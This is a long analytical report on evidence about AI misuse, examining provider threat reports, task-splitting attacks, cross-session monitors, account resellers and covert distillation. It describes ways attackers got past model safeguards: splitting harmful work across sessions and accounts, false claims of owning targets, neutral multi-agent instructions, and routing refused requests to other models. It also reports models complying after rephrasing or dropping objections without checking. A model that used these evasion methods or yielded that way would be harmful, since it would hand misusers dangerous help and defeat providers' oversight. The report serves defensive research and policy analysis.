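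Anthropic hopes that such information will give governments time to respond with policy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. Other companies have similar information. In the same week, Google reported that someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making biological weapons, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026).

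An observer can see what people do without knowing why they do it. For *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz interviewed two biosecurity specialists who had reviewed Anthropic's report before its release. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the biological cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also spoke of bad actors. But Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and a government that acted on the specialists' reading could punish people for vaccine research.

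Anthropic also can't know what intelligence services know. It identified one group of hackers as Russian partly because its findings matched public reporting. In July, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft had published an account of how the same group stole data from hotel guests. A provider's findings are therefore most useful when combined with other organizations' findings.

A provider learns the most from people it hasn't yet turned away. Anthropic could read weeks of the bird flu researcher's plans because the weaker models kept answering. If every Claude model had refused from the start, the researcher would probably have left, and Anthropic would have learned much less.

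### Evidence from a company that sells hosted access

Almost all of the evidence about these cases comes from Anthropic, which makes its money by selling access to hosted models. Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company was also planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Capital FM notes that AI companies regularly publish reports like Anthropic's to show that they catch misuse.

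Published criticism has mostly accused Anthropic of exaggerating how dangerous its models are. When it restricted Mythos in April 2026, critics called the decision a marketing ploy, as Small reported. In November 2025, Anthropic had claimed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude for a largely automated cyberattack. Some independent researchers replied that AI agents of the time weren't capable of this, and critics pointed out that only a few of the dozens of attacks had succeeded, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The doubts about capability concern the agents of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing several unrelated groups that worked the same way.

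If the critics are right, the case for access control is weaker, because restricting access to a model matters less when the model is less useful to the people kept out. Anthropic benefits when people believe that its models are powerful enough to be dangerous and that its safeguards are good enough to contain them.

The report includes failures that an advertisement would leave out. In one surveillance case, Claude refused a request and then complied after the user rephrased it. In another, it helped across many sessions without any safeguard stopping it. These admissions make it less likely that Anthropic invented or distorted the cases. But Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel activity, so readers can't use the report to work out what share of misuse the company's safeguards stop.

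The report also can't include misuse that Anthropic never noticed. In the contractor episode that The Next Web described, Anthropic's biology filters failed without alerting anyone. A setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters had flagged. After finding the problem, Anthropic had a Claude model check every message people sent during the affected period. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

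This episode supports both sides. A safeguard can stop working without the provider noticing, and any misuse during that time would be missing from the provider's reports. But Anthropic had kept the conversations and could search them afterward, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done.

Outside review would help, but how much depends on what the reviewers can see. Weber and Monarez reviewed a report rather than the conversations behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed another of Anthropic's self-assessments, about the risk of AI automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence but thought the argument overlooked an important possibility. A company can report its evidence fairly and still draw too favourable a conclusion from it. Anthropic's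 Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports but, according to Mowshowitz, didn't do so for the August 2026 edition.

The independent evidence is better on how well the safeguards resist attack. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and Anthropic says testers at the US Commerce Department agreed that the model's safeguards were extremely strong. Neither result shows how often Anthropic catches people who misuse Claude without a jailbreak. The company could estimate this by paying testers to misuse Claude through ordinary accounts, without warning its investigators, and counting how many of the testers the investigators catch.

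## Splitting harmful work into harmless-looking requests

A user who splits a harmful task into requests that the provider allows doesn't need a jailbreak. In 2024, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that people can complete harmful tasks by combining a capable model that refuses such tasks with a weaker model that doesn't, even though neither would complete them alone. Researchers have since tested whether a provider can recognise the pieces by judging many requests together.

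### Why a filter can't recognise a fragment

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing emails also applies to the pieces of a larger task. Suppose a web developer asks a model for a login page that matches her company's website, and a phisher asks for the same page in the same words to put on a fake site and collect passwords. A classifier that receives only the request has to treat them alike. In his next conversation, the phisher can ask for a password-reset email, which ordinary companies also need.

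A better classifier would not solve the problem of harmful work split into harmless-looking requests, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). In practice, though, a phisher may word his request a little differently from a developer, and that difference could help a classifier tell them apart.

Sometimes harmful work looks harmless without being split. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the characters talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

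### How much splitting helps an attacker

To measure what splitting adds, researchers need questions that a capable model refuses and a weak model can't answer. Many older tests don't have both properties. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered rather than refused more than 99.9 percent of the questions in a leading test of dangerous knowledge.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a harder test. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if three capable models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to answer, and two weaker open-weight models usually answered incorrectly. Only 50 of 4,800 candidate biology questions met these criteria, along with some on cybersecurity.

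They measured uplift as the share of questions an attacker gets right with the capable model's help, minus the share the weak model gets right alone. The weak model did about as well as guessing. In the splitting attack, it broke each question into smaller ones for the capable model and worked out an answer from the replies. The researchers compared this with asking directly and with four kinds of jailbreak:

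| Model attacked | Correct when asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best splitting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting made the most difference on GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question and resisted jailbreaks best. It worked no better than a jailbreak on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions anyway. If a company invests heavily in stopping jailbreaks, splitting may therefore become the easier way to misuse its models.

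Splitting also has drawbacks for the attacker. GPT-5 answered only 48.3 percent of the smaller questions. On harmless questions, splitting gave worse results than asking directly, which suggests that something is lost when a weak model combines the answers. Choosing the right option in a multiple-choice test is also much easier than carrying out a biological project, and the answer key may contain errors because it was based on what three other models agreed on.

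Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested whole projects instead of quiz questions. They wrote out the steps for making a phishing kit and a crude incendiary weapon, and gave them to nine models in three ways. They counted an attack as a success if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist. Attacks succeeded 18.7 percent of the time when all the steps were in one prompt, 26 percent when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4 percent when each step had its own session.

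The models behind these averages differed widely. Splitting did little to raise the success rate against GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.6 Sol never produced any item on the weapon checklist. Isak and Dressman consider 20 runs for each combination of model, task and method too few to rank the models. The steps came from people who already knew how to divide the work, so a novice would probably do worse.

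### Judging a user's requests together

A provider that keeps a user's history can look for patterns across requests. Brown and colleagues first measured how well a classifier does without that history. They tested Llama Guard, an open-weight classifier from Meta, and scored it by how often it rated a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A perfect classifier would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on fragments. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

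That is a demanding test, because the harmless prompts were also fragments of biology questions, ones that models answer without refusing. The result suggests that real fragments carry some signs of the task they came from, but weak ones.

The researchers then judged users instead of individual prompts. The simplest method is to look at a user's most recent requests, up to about a hundred. An attacker can defeat this by asking enough ordinary questions to push the suspicious ones out of that set. Brown and colleagues therefore kept the 30 most suspicious requests from a user's whole history and had a second model decide whether they looked like misuse when taken together.

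When a large model, Llama 3 70B, made that decision, the score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the history helps much more when the model judging it can work out what the requests have in common. Newer models may well do better, but when attackers mixed in enough harmless questions, false alarms rose considerably for every classifier tested.

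Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, tracks what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious each request seems. Experts first list the components of each attack they are worried about. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After every session, a model checks the AI assistant's answers against the list and marks each component 1 if the user got it and 0 if not. Magnet combines the sessions with a logical OR, so a component stays at 1 once any session has supplied it.

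Suppose a user's first session gives (1, 0, 0), the second gives (0, 0, 0) and the third gives (0, 1, 0). The combined record is (1, 1, 0), so the user has two of the three components. If the provider has set the threshold at two thirds, Magnet flags the account. Empty sessions like the second don't lower the total, no matter how many there are.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a detector that judged each session separately and one that kept only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history. They used 336 scenarios, a mix of attacks, failed attacks and real conversations with ChatGPT. Recall is the share of attacks a detector catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

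| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% (calculated from its other scores) |

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all. Magnet beat the 20-message detector by three percentage points, or about five attacks if half of the scenarios were attacks. Its advantage was clearer when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the 20-message detector's recall fell from 59 to 43 percent, while Magnet's fell from 73 to 66 percent.

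Magnet can find only attacks that an expert has already broken into components, so it would miss a new kind of attack. Its permanent record could also make honest customers look suspicious. A freelance web developer might request a login form, an email template and hosting instructions within a few months, all for different clients. The longer she stays a customer, the more components her record will contain. A provider could let old entries expire, but a patient attacker could then wait for each entry to expire before requesting the next component.

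Both teams assumed that the provider knows which requests come from the same person. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that an attacker could spread the work over several accounts, and suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or network address.

### False alarms among a million accounts

A monitor can be accurate and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because few customers misuse the model. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are misusing the model, and its monitor catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It flags 90 guilty accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged accounts are guilty.

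For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only 90 of the 999,900 innocent accounts, or 0.009 percent. That is about one-eleventh of the earlier error rate. Catching more of the guilty accounts would help much less. At that earlier rate, only 9 percent of the flags would be correct even if the monitor caught all 100 guilty accounts.

The published detectors seem to be far from such error rates. If half of Isak and Dressman's scenarios were attacks, Magnet's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 6 of 168 harmless ones, or 3.6 percent. At that rate, a provider with a million accounts would flag about 36,000 innocent customers to find 75 misusers. The rate among ordinary customers might be much lower, because they rarely attempt attacks and the harmless scenarios included failed ones. But a test with a few hundred scenarios can't show whether a detector makes one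 mistake in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

How much this matters depends on what the provider does with a flag. If it automatically bans every flagged account, 1,000 innocent people in the example lose access. If it investigates first, it reviews about twelve accounts for each misuser it finds, which is reasonable when the possible harm is serious. A second check can also narrow the list. If it keeps the flag on 90 percent of the guilty accounts and 5 percent of the innocent ones, 81 guilty and 50 innocent accounts remain, so about 62 percent of the remaining flags are correct.

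The second check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the first monitor flags a vaccine researcher's questions, a second monitor probably will too. An investigator who can find out where she works has much better evidence than a second monitor that reads the same questions.

### When a provider can't link the accounts

Sun and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, asked what happens when an attacker sends each piece of a task from a different account and the provider can't link the accounts. For example, three accounts might each ask for one component of a phishing kit. They could belong to three unrelated developers, or to one phisher who will combine the answers on his own computer. If the requests and account details are the same in both cases, a monitor has to make the same decisions in both.

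More computing power doesn't solve this. Sun and colleagues imagined an ideal monitor with unlimited computation, the full history of requests, and perfect knowledge of which component each request would supply and of every link between accounts that the provider could establish. Even this monitor can't determine what happens to the answers after they leave the service. Examining the answers or the model's internal states doesn't reveal this either, because both are products of the same requests.

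They first considered an attacker who plans all the requests in advance and doesn't try again when one fails. The monitor's chance of stopping this attacker depends on who else makes the same requests. Suppose most honest developers who want login pages have used the service for months, while the attacker's requests come from accounts opened that morning. The provider can then refuse login pages to new accounts and inconvenience few honest developers. If honest developers also open new accounts often, the monitor can't tell them from the attacker, and it can stop more attacks only by refusing more honest developers.

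The ideal monitor fails even in its favourable case if the attacker can retry. Suppose the provider is willing to refuse 1 percent of honest requests for these components, and a task has four components, about the average in the researchers' tests. If the monitor refused honest and harmful requests at random at that rate, all four components would get through on the first attempt 96 percent of the time. The attacker could resend any refused request from another account. Sun and colleagues proved that for any fixed low limit on refusals of honest requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as retries increase, even if the monitor chooses its refusals cleverly.

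Researchers tested this kind of splitting on 91 software tasks that models refuse when asked directly. The tasks had 365 components in total, and the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same components. They required a monitor to refuse no more than 1 percent of those harmless requests and no more than 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. All ten monitors tested either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On kinds of task new to the monitors, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

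An attacker that used refusals to decide what to try next succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for one that kept to a fixed approach. A provider could make learning from refusals harder by not immediately revealing which requests it has identified as suspicious.

The proof assumes that the attacker has a supply of accounts the provider can't link to each other, that the task divides completely into pieces ordinary users also request, and that the attacker can divide the task and assemble the results. Some dangerous work won't divide this way because one essential piece is something hardly any honest user would request. A classifier can refuse that piece no matter who asks for it.

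Providers can do the most to address the assumption about accounts. Sun and colleagues conclude that this assumption needs additional evidence or control, such as reliable links between identities or a charge that makes new identities expensive. Attackers can buy false accounts, but one who needs a new account for every retry may run out of money or make a mistake that links the accounts.

The researchers also measure only whether the attacker gets all the pieces. A provider that discovered the attack a week later would fail their test, even though it could then warn the victims. Their result is therefore much stronger evidence that monitoring can't reliably prevent split tasks than that it is useless against them.

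### Splitting in real cases

Splitting has been used in real attacks, though published cases seldom show how much difference it made. The clearest comparison comes from an Iranian operator whom Anthropic calls GTG-30006. He used free Claude accounts registered under 16 one-person organisations to build malicious software and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Some of the pages were disguised as tools for getting around internet censorship.

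Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests. He also split the project into tasks that looked like ordinary web development and continued it in later, smaller sessions, where Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those tasks, so the size of the difference is unknown. He still ended up with fake login pages and a program that could record keystrokes and take screenshots. Anthropic eventually linked the accounts, so they weren't unlinkable in the sense Sun and colleagues assume.

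The missile engineers in northern Yemen also split their work so that no session revealed the whole plan, and they hid what their software was for. Their three programmes were a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but enough got through for them to develop guidance software.

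In GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers divided their attacks on about 30 organisations into innocent-looking tasks and gave Claude the false role of a cybersecurity employee, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. The summary says that Claude automated 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for critical decisions. That percentage measures labour saved rather than damage, since only a few of the attacks succeeded.

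The most detailed evidence from outside the AI companies is Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026). Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, studied records that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini left on attackers' machines. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake (Axios, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

Talos found that splitting dangerous work across sessions and files was an effective way around safeguards. Its best example is Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into computer networks. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow role, and wrote 15 sets of instructions for different stages of an attack. No agent had the whole objective, and the wording of the instructions was neutral rather than openly hostile. The operators broke into several networks, mainly in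 Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

Many attackers didn't need to split up their work. Talos names false claims of ownership as one of the most common methods, although the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* focuses on splitting. Often an attacker only had to say that he owned the target server. Others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay people to find flaws.

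In one case, a model told the operator of a bulk email system that his plan resembled phishing. He replied that the recipients were his own former users, and the model dropped its objection without checking. It also invented an explanation for address list names that did not fit his claim. Splitting the work into separate requests would not have made this easier for him. Monitoring across requests might have helped, because he described the same lists elsewhere as belonging to other audiences.

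Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection, but its logs also contain refusals. Several would-be bug hunters got requests for proof of authorisation from models, and one model refused to run an exploit against a live website. Another built the basic version of a man's tool for flooding websites with traffic, then repeatedly objected to the project. A monitor that detects a harmful project late may still limit what the attacker can do with it.

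### Which misusers the records contain

Anthropic's cases involve people it caught, and the Talos cases involve people who left their files exposed, so neither group is a random sample of people who misuse AI.

A provider is more likely to catch someone who trips a classifier, reuses a suspicious network address or explains too much about his plans than someone who splits his work well across accounts the provider can't connect. Its records will therefore tend to make splitting look less effective than it is. Anthropic's preference for notable cases may also make the typical misuser seem more sophisticated than he is.

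Exposed files can reveal attackers whom the provider's safeguards missed entirely. They can also show a user leaving one company's model for another, which neither company could see in full. But they overrepresent careless people and people whose coding tools store records locally. They also make safeguards look weaker than they are, because someone who gave up after one refusal would leave much less for researchers to find than someone who spent weeks on a project.

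A third kind of record comes from the victims. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who broke into a server and used it to launch further attacks. The server's owner copied the attacker's working files before cleaning the machine. Such records can exist even if the attacker never publishes anything by accident, but they leave out attackers whose victims never notice them.

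Splitting appears in both provider reports and the exposed logs, so the evidence for it probably doesn't just reflect how one company looks for misuse. None of these sources can show how common it is, because that would require knowing how many attackers tried it, including those who failed and those nobody found.

Providers and outside researchers could better estimate the share of attackers that providers catch by comparing their records. If Talos gave a provider the accounts in its logs, the provider could count how many it had already banned. If it had banned 30 out of 100, that would suggest it catches roughly 30 percent of attackers like these, and probably a smaller share of careful ones, since people who leave their files online are likely to make other mistakes.

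### What the users gained

How much the models helped people depended heavily on their existing skill. Cisco Talos found that novices could make working malicious tools, but couldn't improve them much or fix them when they failed. Skilled users built far more capable systems and steadily found previously unknown software flaws.

The man with the traffic-flooding tool is a good example of a novice. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions but understood little of the code meant to direct them, so he had to persuade a resistant model to help with each repair. In another case, a model helped a fairly inexperienced security tester try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked.

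Limited capabilities can still allow serious harm. A French-speaking operator whom Talos considers a novice-to-intermediate programmer used AI to turn published research on a software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. Because the flaw was already known, he only had to use it before the owners repaired their systems. His target list had 9,180 machines, and he collected material from 54 of them.

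*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* seems to conflict with Talos's findings. It reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average, only slightly fewer than the most skilled, who used about 20. But it counted what attackers did with AI, while Talos looked at how well the results worked. A model can run a technique for someone who doesn't understand it, and that person may still be stuck when it fails.

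The Yemeni group already had the hardware and some expertise, and Claude took the place of software engineers it would otherwise have needed. Claude's help didn't guarantee a working weapon, and when the group's test rocket apparently failed, the group came back within hours to find out why. Anthropic then banned the accounts it had linked to the group, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

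Splitting a task may come to require less expertise, because models can do it. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, the weak model that divided the questions couldn't answer them itself. After the researchers trained it on 700 examples of how to divide harmless questions, and had it divide questions into more pieces, its success rate against GPT-5 rose from 45.3 to 50.6 percent. A novice with such a tool might not need to know how to divide a task, but would still have to recognise a wrong answer and carry out the work.

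## Resellers, false identities and switching models

Sun and colleagues' proof assumes that an attacker can get many accounts that the provider can't link to each other. Resellers already sell such access. Their likely customers include people who split up harmful work, people who live where the provider doesn't offer its model, people who have lost an account to a ban, and people who work for a rival AI company that wants to copy the model.

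### How excluded users get in

A reseller uses its own server to forward customers' questions to a hosted model from an account in a permitted country, then returns the answers. The provider receives each full question, but the name, payment card and network address attached to it belong to the reseller's account. Anthropic reports that resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards.

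Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks that spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and the cloud companies that also sell Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed requests from AI companies with those of unrelated customers, which made detection harder. When Anthropic bans an account in such a network, another account replaces it.

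Resellers also use stolen API keys. A key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account to bill. Anyone with a copy can use it, and companies often accidentally leave keys in public code, phone apps and websites. A thief can sell the key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and the provider's records will list those requests under the owner's account.

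In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated among the keys, so its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list. Checking customers' identities would not have helped, because the accounts belonged to real customers.

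Stolen keys don't give access to every model. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its keys for several providers' models, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't released, and all of them failed.

People who buy from resellers take a risk too. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their Claude logins. It then sold the logins to other resellers.

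A reseller can also get in through a business that has zero data retention, which leaves investigators with no conversations to review.

### The chikungunya platform

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case in which people combined most of these methods. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever for weeks or months and has no licensed treatment. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which means genetically altering an organism to give it a new or stronger property, in this case the ability to spread and to escape the immune system. Like the bird flu research, this work is dual use.

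The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request. The company investigated anyway because of the subject and the institute.

Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent their requests through servers in the United States and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. Anthropic says the blocked request would normally have gone through this platform, so it may have discovered the platform only because this one arrived by another route.

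The platform's developers used Claude themselves, through resellers and fake accounts that the zero-retention arrangement didn't cover. They described academic researchers as customers sensitive to being blocked. To keep those customers happy, they built fallback routing, which sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform in May, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks the operator was developing the platform using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

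The developers then changed the routing so that biology requests went to more permissive models. Before releasing the change, they tested it with requests that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developers presented it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

This change makes such users harder to detect. Anthropic began its investigation because a dangerous request had reached Claude and a classifier had blocked it. If the platform sends the next dangerous request straight to another company, Anthropic has nothing to investigate. A strict classifier gives an operator a good reason to do this, since every block annoys a customer and may attract attention.

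Meanwhile, the chikungunya research continued. Claude helped edit documents that described the changes to the virus as removing functions rather than adding them. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. According to The Next Web, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone intended to make a weapon, but he found gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning.

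In this case the classifier worked much better than the regional rules or the bans. It stopped Claude from helping the researchers with the most dangerous request. The effect on their work depends on which models answered instead, and Anthropic doesn't name them.

### One account with a dozen customers

In a second biological case in the report, a reseller's account looked to the provider like a single user. Someone created the Claude account with a randomly generated email address and soon began using it through servers that hid where the traffic came from. More than a dozen unrelated customers were behind the account, and they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

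One customer used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The application came from a state-associated laboratory and concerned orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. It proposed to study genes that these viruses use to disable the immune system, and to show that a virus is weaker without one of them. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to disable the immune system. The classifiers let the work through because its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

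Relays of this kind make cross-request monitoring harder. A detector like Magnet adds up everything an account has obtained, on the assumption that one person will use it. When a dozen people share the account, their combined requests may look like a project that none of them is working on. The one customer who deserves attention may also be responsible for only an hour of the traffic.

The relay is easier to recognise. Few individuals send tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Anthropic also traced the operator's logins to proxy servers that a banned group of accounts had used. A provider may therefore be able to recognise a reseller's account without knowing which of the reseller's customers is dangerous. Banning the account cuts off all of them, but each can look for another reseller.

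### Covert distillation

Some of the heaviest users of resellers are AI companies, which need huge numbers of answers to train their own models. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that this method, called distillation, is "not inherently nefarious", since major companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way. Anthropic objects to covert, industrial-scale distillation of its models without permission, which is usually done through fraudulent accounts.

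In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was accusing seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
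| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to train three versions of its Qwen model.

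An earlier count was much lower. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. If both counts are right, at least 122 million exchanges took place between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. That fits the reported peak, and would mean most of the campaign happened after Anthropic complained to the senators. But Anthropic may also have since discovered more of the earlier traffic. The account numbers are harder to reconcile, since Anthropic reported almost 25,000 in the letter.

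Some companies obtained models' answers to questions that other people had asked. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, whose suppliers had logged what people asked Claude through other applications. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, and Anthropic concludes that its purpose was to collect training data.

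Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One user, whom Anthropic considers probably linked to the Chinese military, thought they were using Moonshot's model when they asked Claude to analyse camera footage of a single person.

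### How the accused replied

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic published its report, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.ai). AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Alibaba had also not answered when Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked about the June letter.

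The next day, China's commerce ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common practice that US companies also use, including on Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The ministry also called the US companies' geographic restrictions unfair terms and said the accusations seemed designed to justify them, according to the fuller statement in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng, formerly of a SenseTime research institute, accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

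The ministry and Toner agree that distillation is a normal technique, so the remaining question is how the companies got their access. Paying with stolen cards would be fraud even if someone thought the restrictions unfair and felt justified in ignoring them. Anthropic's totals come from its own logs, which outsiders can't easily check. In February, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek and others of distilling American models, in a memo to a US House committee, according to written testimony by Mahmood.

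### What a distilled model inherits

Distillation can copy a model's capabilities without copying its safeguards against misuse. The new model learns to imitate the original's answers, but the classifiers, account checks and monitoring stay with the original's provider. Refusal behavior could also be copied, but only if the training data contained refusals, and a company that wants a more capable model has little reason to keep those. The company can build its own safeguards, but distillation doesn't require it to.

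Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It says this is because the new model picks up general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task. Anthropic bases this claim on its "own research" but cites no paper and gives no method or measurements. The same is true of its claim that distillation produces large gains in coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected.

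If the first claim is right, classifiers can't prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading this way. A classifier that looks for questions about biological weapons wouldn't flag a distiller's millions of harmless questions about programming. This would resemble splitting, except that the pieces need not relate to the eventual harm. If the effect is small, distillation is mainly a commercial problem for Anthropic. To judge which is true, outsiders would need to know how much better a distilled model does on dangerous tasks than the same model trained without Claude's answers.

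It is also unclear how much these companies depend on distillation. According to Just Security, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. The companies' own research may also have contributed, and if a company could have reached the same ability alone, distillation saved it time and money.

A provider can make its answers less useful for training other models. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, because the full text is what many distillers want most. One company responded by testing over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the full reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. An attacker who can keep trying needs only a few successes, as in Sun and colleagues' proof.

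### What a ban can and can't undo

A ban works best against someone who needs the model every day. The Chinese dating-app studio used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and each conversation stopped if Claude stopped answering. The studio already used other companies' models for smaller jobs and might have moved the conversations to one of them, but a ban interrupted its business until it did.

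A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to design and program Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags those who use encryption.

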